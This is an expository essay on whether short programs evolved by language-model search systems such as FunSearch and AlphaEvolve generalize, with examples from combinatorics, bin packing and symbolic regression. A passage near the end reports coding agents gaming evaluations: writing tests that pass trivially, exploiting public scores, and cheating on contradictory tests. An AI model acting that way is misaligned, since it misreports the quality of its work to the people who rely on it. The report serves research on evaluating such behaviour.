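The mathematical gain was small. The best earlier bound already had the same first two terms, followed by an unspecified error of order *p*, so AlphaEvolve improved only the later terms. It also found constructions in four and five dimensions that match the first two terms of the known bounds and refine the later ones. These proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked them by hand. After a change of variables, the four-dimensional set matches a published one everywhere outside a three-dimensional slice. The researchers hadn't explicitly given AlphaEvolve that publication,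 but the language model may have seen it in training.

Nikodym sets gave a messier result. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and again smaller is better. AlphaEvolve's first promising construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces of high degree, which Deep Think had trouble analyzing. People simplified it by hand, using surfaces of lower degree and more probabilistic ideas. For any fixed dimension *d* of at least 3, this produced a set of size at most about

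$$p^d - \left(\frac{d-2}{\log 2} + 1\right) p^{d-1} \log p$$

which improved on the best known construction. AlphaEvolve's own version was not optimal, but it gave people the starting point. The final result supports the description-length argument only in part. The surfaces did become simpler, but a set that relies on random choices generally has no short description.

Another experiment with Nikodym sets shows how much the prompt can contribute. In two dimensions, when the number of elements *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew of sets with about *q*<sup>2</sup> − *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* of the *q*<sup>2</sup> points. The researchers then told it that the smaller size was possible, but not how to achieve it, and it eventually found several constructions of that size.

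In AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, Georgiev and colleagues wanted interpretable programs that work across a wide range of sizes *n*. They found that programs generalized better when the system was shown its previous best solutions only for small *n*. A program then can't copy the answers for larger sizes, so it needs a rule that produces them. This is compatible with the Occam bound, under which more examples give a stronger guarantee, because the evaluator can still score each program on large *n*.

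FunSearch has had more mixed results across sizes. Ellenberg and colleagues used their open version of FunSearch to evolve priority functions for choosing points on an *n*-by-*n* grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. A function evolved on a 9-by-9 grid did better than a random order on much larger grids. It mainly favored points near the edge, where points tend to be farther apart and isosceles triangles rarer. The researchers admit that this hadn't occurred to them. When they joined opposite edges of the grid so that it had no boundary, most of the advantage over a random order disappeared.

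Scoring a function on several grid sizes helped it generalize on the grid without edges but not on the ordinary grid. A tactic that generalizes can still fall well short of the best solution. On a 32-by-32 grid, the function found on the 9-by-9 grid chose 46 points, while the largest possible set has 56.

### A hypercube for every power of two

The strongest case for the argument concerns permutations. Two entries of a permutation form an inversion if the larger one comes first. One permutation lies above another in the Bruhat order if a series of swaps, each increasing the number of inversions, turns the lower one into the upper one. If *y* lies above *x*, the interval from *x* to *y* contains both of them and every permutation in between.

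Some of these intervals are hypercubes of some dimension *d*, meaning that their members match the 2<sup>*d*</sup> strings of zeros and ones of length *d*, and going up in the order corresponds to changing zeros to ones. Small intervals are often hypercubes, but large ones rarely are. For permutations of seven things, 93% of the intervals whose top has three more inversions than their bottom are hypercubes. When the difference is nine, only 64 out of 313,063 are, and when it is ten, none are. One might guess from these figures that the largest dimension grows only in proportion to *n*. Nathan Reading had constructed hypercubes of dimension about 1.5*n*.

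Ellenberg and colleagues proved that for *n* = 2<sup>*m*</sup> there is a hypercube of dimension *m*·2<sup>*m*−1</sup>, which is half of *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*. This is within a factor of two of the best possible, because a hypercube of dimension *d* contains 2<sup>*d*</sup> permutations and only *n*! exist, so *d* must be less than *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*.

The bottom permutation of this hypercube is the bit reversal. To build it for *n* = 8, write each position from 0 to 7 as three binary digits and read them backwards:

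| Position | In binary | Reversed | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 | 0 |
| 1 | 001 | 100 | 4 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 | 2 |
| 3 | 011 | 110 | 6 |
| 4 | 100 | 001 | 1 |
| 5 | 101 | 101 | 5 |
| 6 | 110 | 011 | 3 |
| 7 | 111 | 111 | 7 |

This gives *x* = (0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7). The top permutation *y* is *x* reversed, (7, 3, 5, 1, 6, 2, 4, 0). *x* has 8 inversions and *y* has 20, a difference of 12, or 3·2<sup>2</sup>. The interval between them contains 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 of the 40,320 permutations of eight elements.

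We can see why this is a hypercube by drawing a permutation as an 8-by-8 grid with one mark in every row and column. The grid can be cut into eight two-by-four rectangles or eight four-by-two rectangles. For both *x* and *y*, every rectangle in either division contains exactly one mark, and the interval consists of exactly the permutations with this property.

The grid can also be cut into rectangles twice as large, which measure two by eight, four by four or eight by two. Each contains two marks, which can be arranged in two ways, one with an inversion and one without. There are four rectangles of each shape, so twelve in all. Switching the arrangement in one rectangle doesn't affect the other eleven, so a permutation in the interval amounts to twelve independent yes-or-no choices. For general *m* there are *m* shapes with 2<sup>*m*−1</sup> rectangles each, which gives the dimension in the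 theorem.

*Hypercube Richardson Varieties from Magic Words* (Elek, 2026) gave a second proof in October 2026. Elek writes the top permutation as a shortest possible sequence of swaps between neighbors. If only one way of deleting swaps leaves a sequence that produces the bottom permutation, the interval is a hypercube. Elek showed that each interval in the theorem has such a sequence.

### How the search arrived at bit reversal

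Ellenberg and colleagues were looking for pairs of permutations with a large *d*-invariant, not for hypercubes. The *d*-invariant is a number computed from the pair by a simple recursion, and it equals the dimension when the interval is a hypercube. They had found pairs by hand with a *d*-invariant of 2*n* − 4 for even *n* and 2*n* − 5 for odd *n*, and they wanted to know whether these values were the largest possible.

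They started with FunSearch, using a prompt that asked for small changes and short code. Within half an hour, it was producing programs that did nearly as well as the hand-made pairs. One run, scored only on *n* = 11, reached 17, which is 2*n* − 5, but the same program reached only 13 for *n* = 13. A second run started from this program and quickly reached 21, again 2*n* − 5, by changing one `n//3` to `n//4`. (The double slash divides and rounds down.) The researchers then tried other values by hand and found that a plain 3 gives 2*n* − 5 for all *n*. Since 11/3 and 13/4 both round down to 3, each run had found the right number but written it as a longer expression that fails at other sizes. The shorter rule was also more general, but both rules get the same score when a search tests only that one *n*.

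The *d*-invariant grew only linearly in *n* for all of FunSearch's programs. The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, scoring each program on every *n* from 10 to 50. Their prompt mentioned the known bound and asked for a general construction instead of a search procedure. After several hours, the results still seemed to grow like 2*n*. By the next morning, AlphaEvolve had found a program whose *d*-invariant grew faster than any multiple of *n*. The run had evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs, and its language model output cost about $70, compared with about $10 for all the FunSearch experiments.

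The advantage within the scored range was modest. At *n* = 16, the new pair has a *d*-invariant of 32, compared with 28 for the old construction, and at *n* = 32 it has 80, compared with 60. At *n* = 1,024, far outside the range, it has 5,120, compared with 2,044.

AlphaEvolve's long program contains superfluous code, including a routine for simulated annealing, a form of random search, that Ellenberg and colleagues believe almost never runs. The program also searches a large class of recursive constructions but always ends up with the same one. In that construction, doubling *n* doubles the *d*-invariant and adds *n*, which gives exactly *m*·2<sup>*m*−1</sup> when *n* = 2<sup>*m*</sup>. The AlphaEvolve prompt no longer asked for short code, so the successful run had less pressure toward short programs than the FunSearch runs that stalled, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

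Bit reversal had appeared earlier in the same run, in programs that later died out. They computed the right permutations when *n* was a power of two but scored very badly at the other 39 sizes. Ellenberg and colleagues point out that a better evaluator would have kept them. The largest possible *d*-invariant never falls as *n* grows, so the evaluator could have credited each size with the best result at that size or any smaller one.

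The researchers also searched the logs for signs that AlphaEvolve had taken the answer from the literature. Mathematicians who study evenly spread sequences of numbers, which are useful for numerical integration, already knew the same permutations. The logs did not mention such sequences but did mention bit-reversal permutations, which programmers know well as a standard step in the fast Fourier transform. The result is therefore equally consistent with short rules being easier to find and with language models tending to produce tricks that are common in human code.

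The hypercube is also an unusually good result. Williamson notes that AlphaEvolve does less well in many other examples, and Ellenberg and colleagues say that its improvements on well-studied problems are typically small and hard to interpret. They suspect it is no coincidence that a large improvement, a readable program and a proof for all sizes occurred together in this case.

### Did searching among programs make the difference?

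A fair test would run two searches with the same budget and scoring function, one changing programs and the other changing objects directly. Published comparisons with direct search generally use the same scoring function but different budgets.

Admissible sets provide the best evidence for program search. SAT solvers, which look for the object directly, had produced the sets behind the earlier capacity bound of 2.2180. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) reports that the FunSearch team could not use a SAT solver to find the sets that FunSearch found. This is an advantage for program search on one family of problems, although whether a solver succeeds depends partly on how people encode the conditions. SAT solvers can also prove that no larger set exists, while FunSearch can only show that a set of a given size exists.

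On other problems, direct methods did better:

| Problem | Program search | Other methods | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points without isosceles triangles, 32-by-32 grid | 52 | 56 (SAT solver, exact maximum) | Not matched |
| The same on a 64-by-64 grid | 96 | 110 (PatternBoost) | Much larger for PatternBoost |
| Narrow admissible tuples, integers up to 5,000 | 582 | 672 (various methods) | Many CPU-years for the other methods |
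| Weak Schur partition into five groups | 195 | 207 (SAT solver) | Not comparable |

The first three rows come from the open version of FunSearch by Ellenberg and colleagues. PatternBoost trains a transformer on the best objects found so far, uses it to generate similar ones, and improves these by local search. For the 64-by-64 grid, it started from a large population of 108-point sets that other methods had found without a language model, so direct search had already beaten FunSearch's 96. Narrow admissible tuples, which are unrelated to admissible sets, are collections of integers that avoid at least one remainder for every prime. The record of 672 comes from a database that number theorists built with various methods, including genetic algorithms.

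FunSearch's results on the grid depended heavily on the skeleton. On the 32-by-32 grid, it reached 46 points with the basic skeleton and reached 52 only with a skeleton that imposes a mirror symmetry. Another skeleton started from the full grid and removed points until no isosceles triangles were left. This version of the problem is mathematically equivalent, but the evolved functions did worse on average than removing points at random. Searching among programs is evidently not enough if the skeleton is poor.

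The last row concerns splitting the numbers from 1 to *N* into five groups so that no group contains two different numbers together with their sum. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) reports that FunSearch managed this up to *N* = 195 and a SAT solver up to 207. The paper attributes the difference to the greedy skeleton, which, unlike the SAT solver, can't change an earlier placement when the next number doesn't fit in any group. People had also helped the SAT solver by building known structure into its conditions. The paper warns that the gap doesn't prove a general limitation of FunSearch. The full settings of the best FunSearch run no longer exist, so nobody can compare the search budgets.

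FunSearch's own results are also difficult to repeat on a small budget. Ellenberg and colleagues tried the eight-dimensional cap set problem with seven language models, using eight short runs for each. The best set had 448 vectors, the size obtained by combining the best cap sets in six and two dimensions (112 × 4). A longer run with 50 times as many tokens reached only 370. It is not surprising that no run found FunSearch's 512-vector set, since 56 runs would miss it about a fifth of the time even at the original success rate, and these runs were far smaller. But some of the models may have been trained on the published function that produces the 512-vector set, and they still didn't reproduce it.

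The comparison that does hold budget and score equal, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), addresses a different question. It compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Every method was given $20 and the same prompts. One of the simpler methods samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other works in rounds, and shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully in the previous round.

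The method with rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. For example, both simple methods found 438 balls that can touch a central ball of the same size in 11 dimensions, while ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve found 593, but it probably had a far larger budget. ShinkaEvolve beat both simple methods on one of the inequalities, with 0.8955 against 0.8795 and 0.8739. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so individual results could easily change.

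All three methods write programs, so the experiment can't show whether searching for programs is better than searching for objects directly. It does cast doubt on the evolutionary part of the explanation, because the two simple methods do about as well as evolution without favoring high scores or short code when choosing what to show the model. If there is a bias toward simple solutions in these problems, it must come from the language model or from using programs at all, not from selection for length.

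Gideoni and colleagues also found that the formulation of a problem mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, all three methods reached 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimize, and all three reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Prompts mattered too. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them. A search method can therefore look better than it is if it is given better prompts than the methods it is compared with.

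Georgiev and colleagues concede that the brute force of ordinary search is hard to beat when scoring an object takes little compute. They got much better results from search mode, in which the evolved program searches for the construction, than from asking for the construction directly. On those problems, writing programs helped mainly by producing good search procedures rather than short descriptions of the objects.

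For hypercubes, nobody has published a direct search with the same budget as AlphaEvolve's. Such a search might well have found pairs with large *d*-invariants, at least for moderate *n*, but it would have returned a separate pair of permutations for each size and left people to work out the pattern. Before AlphaEvolve produced its program, the researchers had found the pair for *n* = 8 themselves but hadn't noticed that the entries were binary numbers read backwards.

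## Whether shorter rules and heuristics do better on new data

Decision rules, such as those for online bin packing, allow a direct test of whether short programs generalize. FunSearch's packing rules did very well when only the number of items changed, but often did badly when the item sizes changed. In other experiments, shorter rules sometimes did better on new data and sometimes worse.

### FunSearch's packing rules

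The standard rule for online bin packing is best fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a replacement on 20 small instances. Each had 120 items with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, and each bin held 150. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then tested the new rule on four benchmark sets, OR1 to OR4. Only OR1 has instances as small as those used in the search. They evolved another rule on five instances of 5,000 items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which resembles the item sizes in many scheduling problems.

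The table shows how many bins each rule used beyond a lower bound on the number needed.

| Test set | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

On the largest instances, which need about 40,000 bins, best fit uses about 1,500 extra bins and FunSearch's rule about 12. The Weibull rule is too short to have memorized its training data. It has about 185 characters without indentation, or 1,500 bits, and the search scored it on 25,000 items, so it has about 0.06 bits per item.

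Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why the rules succeed. (This is Julien Herrmann, not the Herrmann who proved the Anti-Occam result.) Suppose a bin has 60 units free and an item of size 50 arrives. Best fit may put it there, which wastes the remaining 10 units because no item is smaller than 20. FunSearch's rule for uniform sizes uses a bin only if the item would leave at most 7 units or more than 21. It therefore reserves the bin with 60 units for an item of at least 53, or for one small enough to leave room for another.

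Waiting helps only if enough items are still to come. This explains why best fit did better on average than the evolved rule when there were fewer than 90 items, and why FunSearch's advantage grows with the number of items.

### When the item sizes change

Most later work on evolved packing rules has kept the distribution of item sizes fixed. *POETS* (2026), for example, evolves rules on Weibull instances of 5,000 items and describes instances of 10,000 items as out-of-distribution, although the item sizes come from the same distribution.

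Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran a much broader test in *Beyond the Hype*, comparing five evolved rules with five standard ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall and had the lowest average excess over the lower bound on bins on all but two datasets. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on every dataset, including one with the same bin capacity and Weibull sizes of a different shape. Its average excess was 113%, compared with 5.85% for best fit.

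Code length didn't predict these results. The longest of the five evolved rules, FunSearch's table of thresholds for uniform sizes, has about 410 characters without indentation and came second of the ten. The shortest, from FunSearch's successor Evolution of Heuristics, has about 140 and came fourth. The Weibull rule that came last is in the middle at 185. Five rules are too few to establish a trend, and they did not all evolve on the same data, but favoring shorter code would have ranked the second-best rule last among the five.

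Sim and colleagues also changed the constants in the code without changing its form, retuning the table of thresholds on five new random instances from its own size distribution. The retuned program is about as long as the original, but its excess on OR4 rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than best fit.

More recent rules have the same weakness. *RAISE* (2026) reports that a rule from Evolution of Heuristics wasted 5.2% of bin space on uniform sizes and 6.3% on normally distributed ones, while best fit wasted 1.7% and 2.8%. *RAISE* searches for instances on which the current rules do badly and uses them to improve the rules. On exponentially distributed sizes, its rule wasted 0.27%, while the Evolution of Heuristics rule wasted 5.3%. Better training cases therefore helped without any extra pressure toward short code.

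The Weibull rule kept its advantage on new items from the same distribution but lost it on items from other distributions. This is consistent with the Occam bound, which only covers new items from the same distribution.

### A packing rule with two numbers

After studying the evolved rules, Herrmann and Pallez wrote a simpler one with two thresholds, *a* and *b*:

1. If the item would leave at most *a* units in some bin, use the fullest bin that has room for it.
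2. Otherwise, use a bin in which it would leave more than *b* units.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

The second step uses a standard rule, such as first fit, to choose among the bins. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, the heuristic used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's on uniformly distributed item sizes. With *a* = 1, *b* = 21 and a second step that picks the emptiest suitable bin, it used 0.12% fewer on Weibull-distributed sizes. Its code has about 150 characters, compared with 410 for FunSearch's table of thresholds.

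The new rule also beat the evolved ones on the other uniform and Weibull distributions that Herrmann and Pallez tried, but they chose the thresholds *a* and *b* separately for each distribution. They acknowledge that their rule is as specialized as FunSearch's when the thresholds are fixed. For instance, if every item is smaller than *b*, the rule can stop filling bins when *b* units are left. With *b* = 21 and a capacity of 100, it could use up to 27% more bins than necessary.

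The form of the rule is what generalizes here, and its shortness helps because its two numbers are easy to retune. All of the experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop. Retuning FunSearch's table means choosing ten thresholds, and when Sim and colleagues tried this, the table got worse.

Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing that something better than best fit existed may have helped them. FunSearch found a good rule without that knowledge, but it did not find the simplest one.

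### Three features or thirty

Program search can also produce longer rules that generalize better than short ones. Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, evolved Python functions that estimate whether a factual claim is false. Each function takes the probabilities that a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, assigns to the words of the claim and returns an uncertainty score. The evaluator measured how often a false claim scored higher than a true one, so guessing gives 50%.

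The search scored candidate functions on one dataset, PopQA. Most runs lasted 500 rounds, with two new functions per round. To keep the functions simple, the prompt included the instruction "Use up to 3 features", where a feature is a quantity computed from the input, such as the average log-probability of the words. The open model gpt-oss-120B followed this instruction, but Anthropic's Claude models typically wrote functions with 10 to 30 features. The best of these was a weighted sum of 36 features.

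Seleznyov and colleagues then tested the functions on unseen PopQA claims and on eight other datasets. The functions written by Claude did better on average than the simpler ones from gpt-oss-120B. The best evolved functions significantly beat the strongest hand-designed method on six of the nine datasets and tied on one.

The shorter functions also did worse on a different task, picking out bad answers in areas such as translation, summarization and mathematics. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is ideal, five functions by Claude scored between 53.7 and 54.5. Of eight by gpt-oss-120B, two scored 54.4 and the other six scored 52.5 or less. A simple existing method, which uses the probability of the whole answer, also scored 54.4. A short rule can depend heavily on the conditions in which it evolved. For example, some of the gpt-oss-120B functions give exponentially more weight to later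 words, which may suit claims of 10 to 25 tokens better than the answers in one of the mathematics datasets, which average 140 tokens.

Seleznyov and colleagues find it surprising that functions with so many features generalize, because classical theory predicts that they will overfit. They conjecture that the language model's prior knowledge, combined with selection among discrete programs, limits overfitting.

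Their control experiment suggests there may have been little overfitting to prevent. They took the 36 features of the best function and fitted new weights by logistic regression, a standard method, instead of evolving them. Both sets of weights scored only slightly lower on unseen PopQA claims than on the training claims: the new weights fell from 0.86 to 0.84, and the evolved weights from 0.84 to 0.83. On the other eight datasets, the evolved weights did slightly better than the new ones for this function and slightly worse for another, and the total difference was about the same size in each case. This suggests that the features matter more than how the weights were found, which fits the first half of the conjecture better than the second. Claude presumably knew which quantities tend to indicate a false claim.

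The experiment doesn't show that complexity itself helps, because the functions with more features also came from different language models. Seleznyov and colleagues also selected the functions differently, taking the top three from each of ten Claude runs but picking 16 varied functions by hand from the 20 gpt-oss-120B runs. A cleaner test would have one model write functions both with and without an enforced limit.

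Among functions written by the same model, higher line counts correlated consistently with higher scores on unseen PopQA claims for only two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Functions from the newer Opus 4.6 clustered around scores of 70 and 50 regardless of length.

Line count is a crude measure, since a single line can compute one feature or ten, and a loop over many features can be short. Other measures, such as the number of operators, gave the same pattern, but they also describe the program's text. Even the positive correlations are hard to interpret, because evolved programs tend to grow while selection raises their scores, so later programs could be longer and better without the length being the cause. The correlations also use only PopQA, so it is unclear whether longer functions did better on the other datasets.

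### Comparing selection criteria directly

*An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) uses more than 1,000 tasks in 25 domains to test whether preferring short programs improves generalization, changing only that preference and keeping everything else the same. In inductive logic programming, a system receives positive and negative examples and searches for logical rules that tell them apart. Their system, Popper, always finds a program that is optimal under the chosen criterion, so a bad result can't be due to a failed search.

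They compared seven criteria. Three of them did best overall:

| Criterion | Average accuracy on new data | Domains where it ranked first or tied |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 88% | 7 |
| Fewest errors, then smallest program | 87% | 15 |
| Errors plus program size (MDL) | 83% | 10 |

The criterion in the middle row is the closest to FunSearch's, since both use length only to choose between programs with equal scores. Adding this tie-breaker changed little in most domains. It lowered accuracy by 4% on a set of Alzheimer's drug data and raised it by 2% on text transformations taken from online forums, where short recursive programs generalized better. Preferring smaller programs typically helped on artificial datasets, where the difference was statistically significant. The difference was not significant on real-world data, and the preference did harm in some domains. Hocquette and Cropper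 suggest that people often build artificial datasets around simple rules, so a preference for small programs suits them.

The performance of the MDL criterion, which minimizes the number of errors plus the number of conditions in the program, depended strongly on the amount of data. It was worst with fewer than ten positive examples and best with more than 100. One task with 64 positive examples shows why. The program with the fewest errors misses 59 of them, wrongly covers two negative examples and has five conditions, for a total of 59 + 2 + 5 = 66. An empty program misses all 64, for a total of 64, so MDL selects the empty program.

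This result arises partly because the criterion counts one error as adding the same description length as one condition, although the two may take very different numbers of bits to encode. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses a different encoding and reports better results, especially when examples are few or unbalanced.

Earlier studies of decision trees had also cast doubt on a general preference for small programs. Hocquette and Cropper cite a 1993 study in which the smallest tree that fit the data often predicted less well than slightly larger ones. A 2011 study concluded that overfitting depends on how many hypotheses a search tests, not on their complexity. A 2007 study, however, found that simpler trees generalize better.

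### Short formulas and limited data

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) introduced a method that tries every formula up to a certain size, so it can't miss a good one. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, explains how it then chooses between them. The method minimizes

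$$L = -\log \hat{\mathcal{L}} + k \log n + L(\theta)$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the probability the formula gives to the data with its best constants, *k* is the number of symbols in the formula, *n* is the number of different symbols, and *L*(θ) is the length of the constants. The method rounds each constant to a precision of about √(12/*I*), where *I* measures how quickly the fit worsens as the constant changes. More digits would cost more bits than they save.

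In one test, the data were 100,000 exact points from a bell curve. The exhaustive method found a seven-symbol formula for the curve. Of five other systems, four did not find the formula and one found a version with 11 symbols.

With real data, the shortest description can favor the wrong formula. Cosmologists describe the expansion rate *H* of the universe with the Friedmann equation, which has seven symbols in its simplest form. Desmond reports that two datasets each favor a formula with five, by 10 and 7 bits:

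$$H^2 = \theta(1+z)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad H^2 = \theta(1+z)^{1+z}$$

Here *z* is the redshift, which is larger for light from earlier times. Within the range of the data, both formulas behave much like the Friedmann equation. But at *z* = 9, *H*² is 100 times today's value under the formula on the left and ten billion times under the one on the right, compared with about 300 times under the Friedmann equation with standard values. Desmond doesn't think either result rules out the Friedmann equation, because with limited data the length of the formula counts for more than small differences in fit.

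One test used artificial data, so the true formula was known. The data related the acceleration of stars in galaxies to the acceleration that the visible matter alone would cause. In the true formula, the stars' acceleration keeps falling as the visible matter's pull weakens. In most of the formulas with the shortest descriptions, it levels off at a constant instead. The data did not extend far enough, or were not precise enough, to reveal the difference.

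### When a lookup table is the shortest program

If there are very few tests, the shortest program that passes them may be a list of the answers. Suppose a function has to convert Roman numerals to numbers, and the evaluator checks five cases. This line passes all of them:

`return {"III":3,"IV":4,"IX":9,"XL":40,"MCMXCIV":1994}[s]`

The lookup table has 56 characters. A compact Python function that handles every Roman numeral takes about 140, because it has to store the values of seven letters and subtract a letter that comes before a larger one. Each additional test adds about nine characters to the table and none to the function, so the function becomes shorter at around 14 tests. With fewer tests, a search that prefers short programs will choose the table, and so will MDL, since both programs fit the tests perfectly and the table is shorter.

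Sometimes a program can pass its tests without even a table. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes tests that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that handles rules for incoming mail. The tests checked a case in which the function should do nothing, so they still passed when the benchmark replaced the function's body with `return 0`. The shortest program that passes these tests therefore does nothing.

This problem appeared in automatic program repair years before coding agents. Early systems edited faulty programs until all the tests passed, and many of their repairs deleted the feature that had failed the tests.

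Coding agents now often exploit visible tests and scores. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) tested 13 agents on 34 machine learning tasks, each with a public score and a hidden test set. Twelve agents exploited the public score on at least one task. GPT-5.4 did so on 97.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.3 Codex on 91.2%. Many runs with these two models soon reached a perfect public score and stopped, and their results on the hidden data were only about average. Agents that did better on the hidden data generally also exploited the public score more often, so greater ability doesn't seem to solve the problem.

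*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes tests so that they contradict the written specification. A solution that follows the specification then fails, so the pass rate measures how often an agent cheats.

These agents don't select programs for length, and they may special-case tests because it is easier than solving the task. But a preference for short programs would not have stopped them, and with only a few tests it would encourage special-casing. Using more tests, or tests the agent can't see, removes the advantage of a lookup table.

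### Text length, behavior and noise

When people call a rule simple, they may mean that its text is short, that its behavior is simple, or that it hasn't fitted the noise in its data. A rule can have some of these properties and lack others.

A rule's text length depends on how someone writes it. In the symbol count used for symbolic regression, tan(*x*) takes 2 bits and sin(*x*)/cos(*x*) takes 10, although they are the same function. Deleting five of the ten thresholds in FunSearch's packing rule for uniform sizes would shorten the program without changing any decision. Those five lower the priority of bins in which the item would leave between 7 and 21 units free, but an empty bin is always available and has a higher priority.

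A short formula can also have extreme behavior. Desmond's method searched for a formula for the energy field that may have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe, and the shortest description was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which has only six symbols. Its value is about 0.00000026 at φ = 0, but at φ = 1 it has more than 1.6 million zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Desmond considers the formula unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory.

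Fitting noise causes a gap between performance on the training data and on new data *from the same source*. The function with 36 features had almost no gap, while a lookup table for Roman numerals would have a very large one despite being shorter than the correct program. A small gap doesn't guarantee good performance on data from a different source. FunSearch's Weibull rule is short and did even better on new Weibull items than on its training sizes, but one couldn't have predicted from either fact that it would use twice as many bins as necessary when the sizes changed.

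## Short programs that give no insight into their output

A program can be short, correct and valid for every size and still give readers no insight into why its output is good. The extreme case is a program that tries every possible solution.

### Exhaustive search is a short description

An exhaustive search for the largest cap set in eight dimensions fits into three lines of Python:

```python
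from itertools import*
P=[*product(range(3),repeat=8)]
print(max((s for r in range(6562)for s in combinations(P,r)if all(any(sum(c)%3 for c in zip(*t))for t in combinations(s,3))),key=len))
```

The program would have to examine about 10<sup>1,975</sup> subsets, so nobody will ever see it finish. Its code is only about 190 characters long, or 1,500 bits, while listing the 512 vectors in FunSearch's best set takes 2,587 bits. The set it would print therefore has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about 1,500 bits.

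The same trick works for any problem with a computable score and finitely many candidates of each size. Let *x*<sub>*n*</sub> be the first best-scoring object of size *n*, in some fixed order. A program for *x*<sub>*n*</sub> needs the evaluator, a loop over the candidates and the number *n*, so

$$K(x_n) \le \log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n + c$$

The constant *c* covers the evaluator and the loop, which are the same for every *n*, and the middle term counts the bits that mark where the digits of *n* end. For *n* = 1,000,000, the terms before *c* total less than 30 bits.

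This bound holds even for bad objects, because a program of nearly the same length prints the worst object, or the thousandth best. So low Kolmogorov complexity alone doesn't imply any structure that a mathematician could use to extend the object to a larger size or prove something about it.

### What a charge for running time excludes

Levin's measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so it rules out this program. But the added term is small for any search that finishes in practice. A billion steps add 30 bits, less than four characters of Python, so a program that tries millions of possibilities counts as nearly as simple as a formula of the same length.

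A short program can also run fast, do no searching, and produce output in which nobody could find a pattern. Suppose the priority function for cap sets ranked the vectors by their SHA-256 hashes. The greedy skeleton would still return a valid cap set, but the ranking would look random. If the function also contained a seed, a search could try a million seeds and keep the one that gave the largest set. The winning seed would take only 20 bits to write down, and it would have won purely by luck.

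In cryptography, a pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. Most cryptographers believe that such generators exist, though nobody has proved it. If one stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has a description of 256 bits plus the length of the generator. That description runs fast, so the output is simple even by time-bounded measures. But a reader who has only the output and a realistic amount of time can't do noticeably better than storing all million bits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this and conclude that time-bounded complexity doesn't measure what such a reader can learn. Levin's measure limits the time it takes to *run* a description, but finding the description can take far longer.

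### Depth, sophistication and epiplexity

Several researchers have tried to define structure separately from shortness. Charles Bennett's logical depth looks at how long an object's short descriptions take to run. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use this version:

$$\mathrm{depth}_c(x) = \min \{\, \mathrm{time}(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + c \,\}$$

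The number *c* is a tolerance, so a program counts if it is at most *c* bits longer than the shortest. A string that repeats "01" is shallow because a very short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains a copy of the string and prints it. An object is very deep if its only short description is an exhaustive search.

A related measure, computational depth, does not need the tolerance. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey, gives its simplest form as time-bounded complexity minus ordinary complexity. If an object has an exhaustive program of 1,500 bits but no fast program shorter than 2,500 bits, its computational depth is at least 1,000 bits. A large value suggests that the short description is useless in practice.

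Sophistication looks at length instead of time. It splits a description into a program *p*, which is supposed to hold the regularities, and data *d*, which hold the rest:

$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| : U(p,d) = x \text{ for some } d,\ |p| + |d| \le K(x) + c \,\}$$

The program must also halt on every possible *d*. For 1,000 coin tosses with exactly 100 tails, the program only has to turn a number into such a sequence, and the data are about 464 bits that identify the sequence. The complexity is in the hundreds of bits but the sophistication is small, which fits the intuition that a biased coin is simple.

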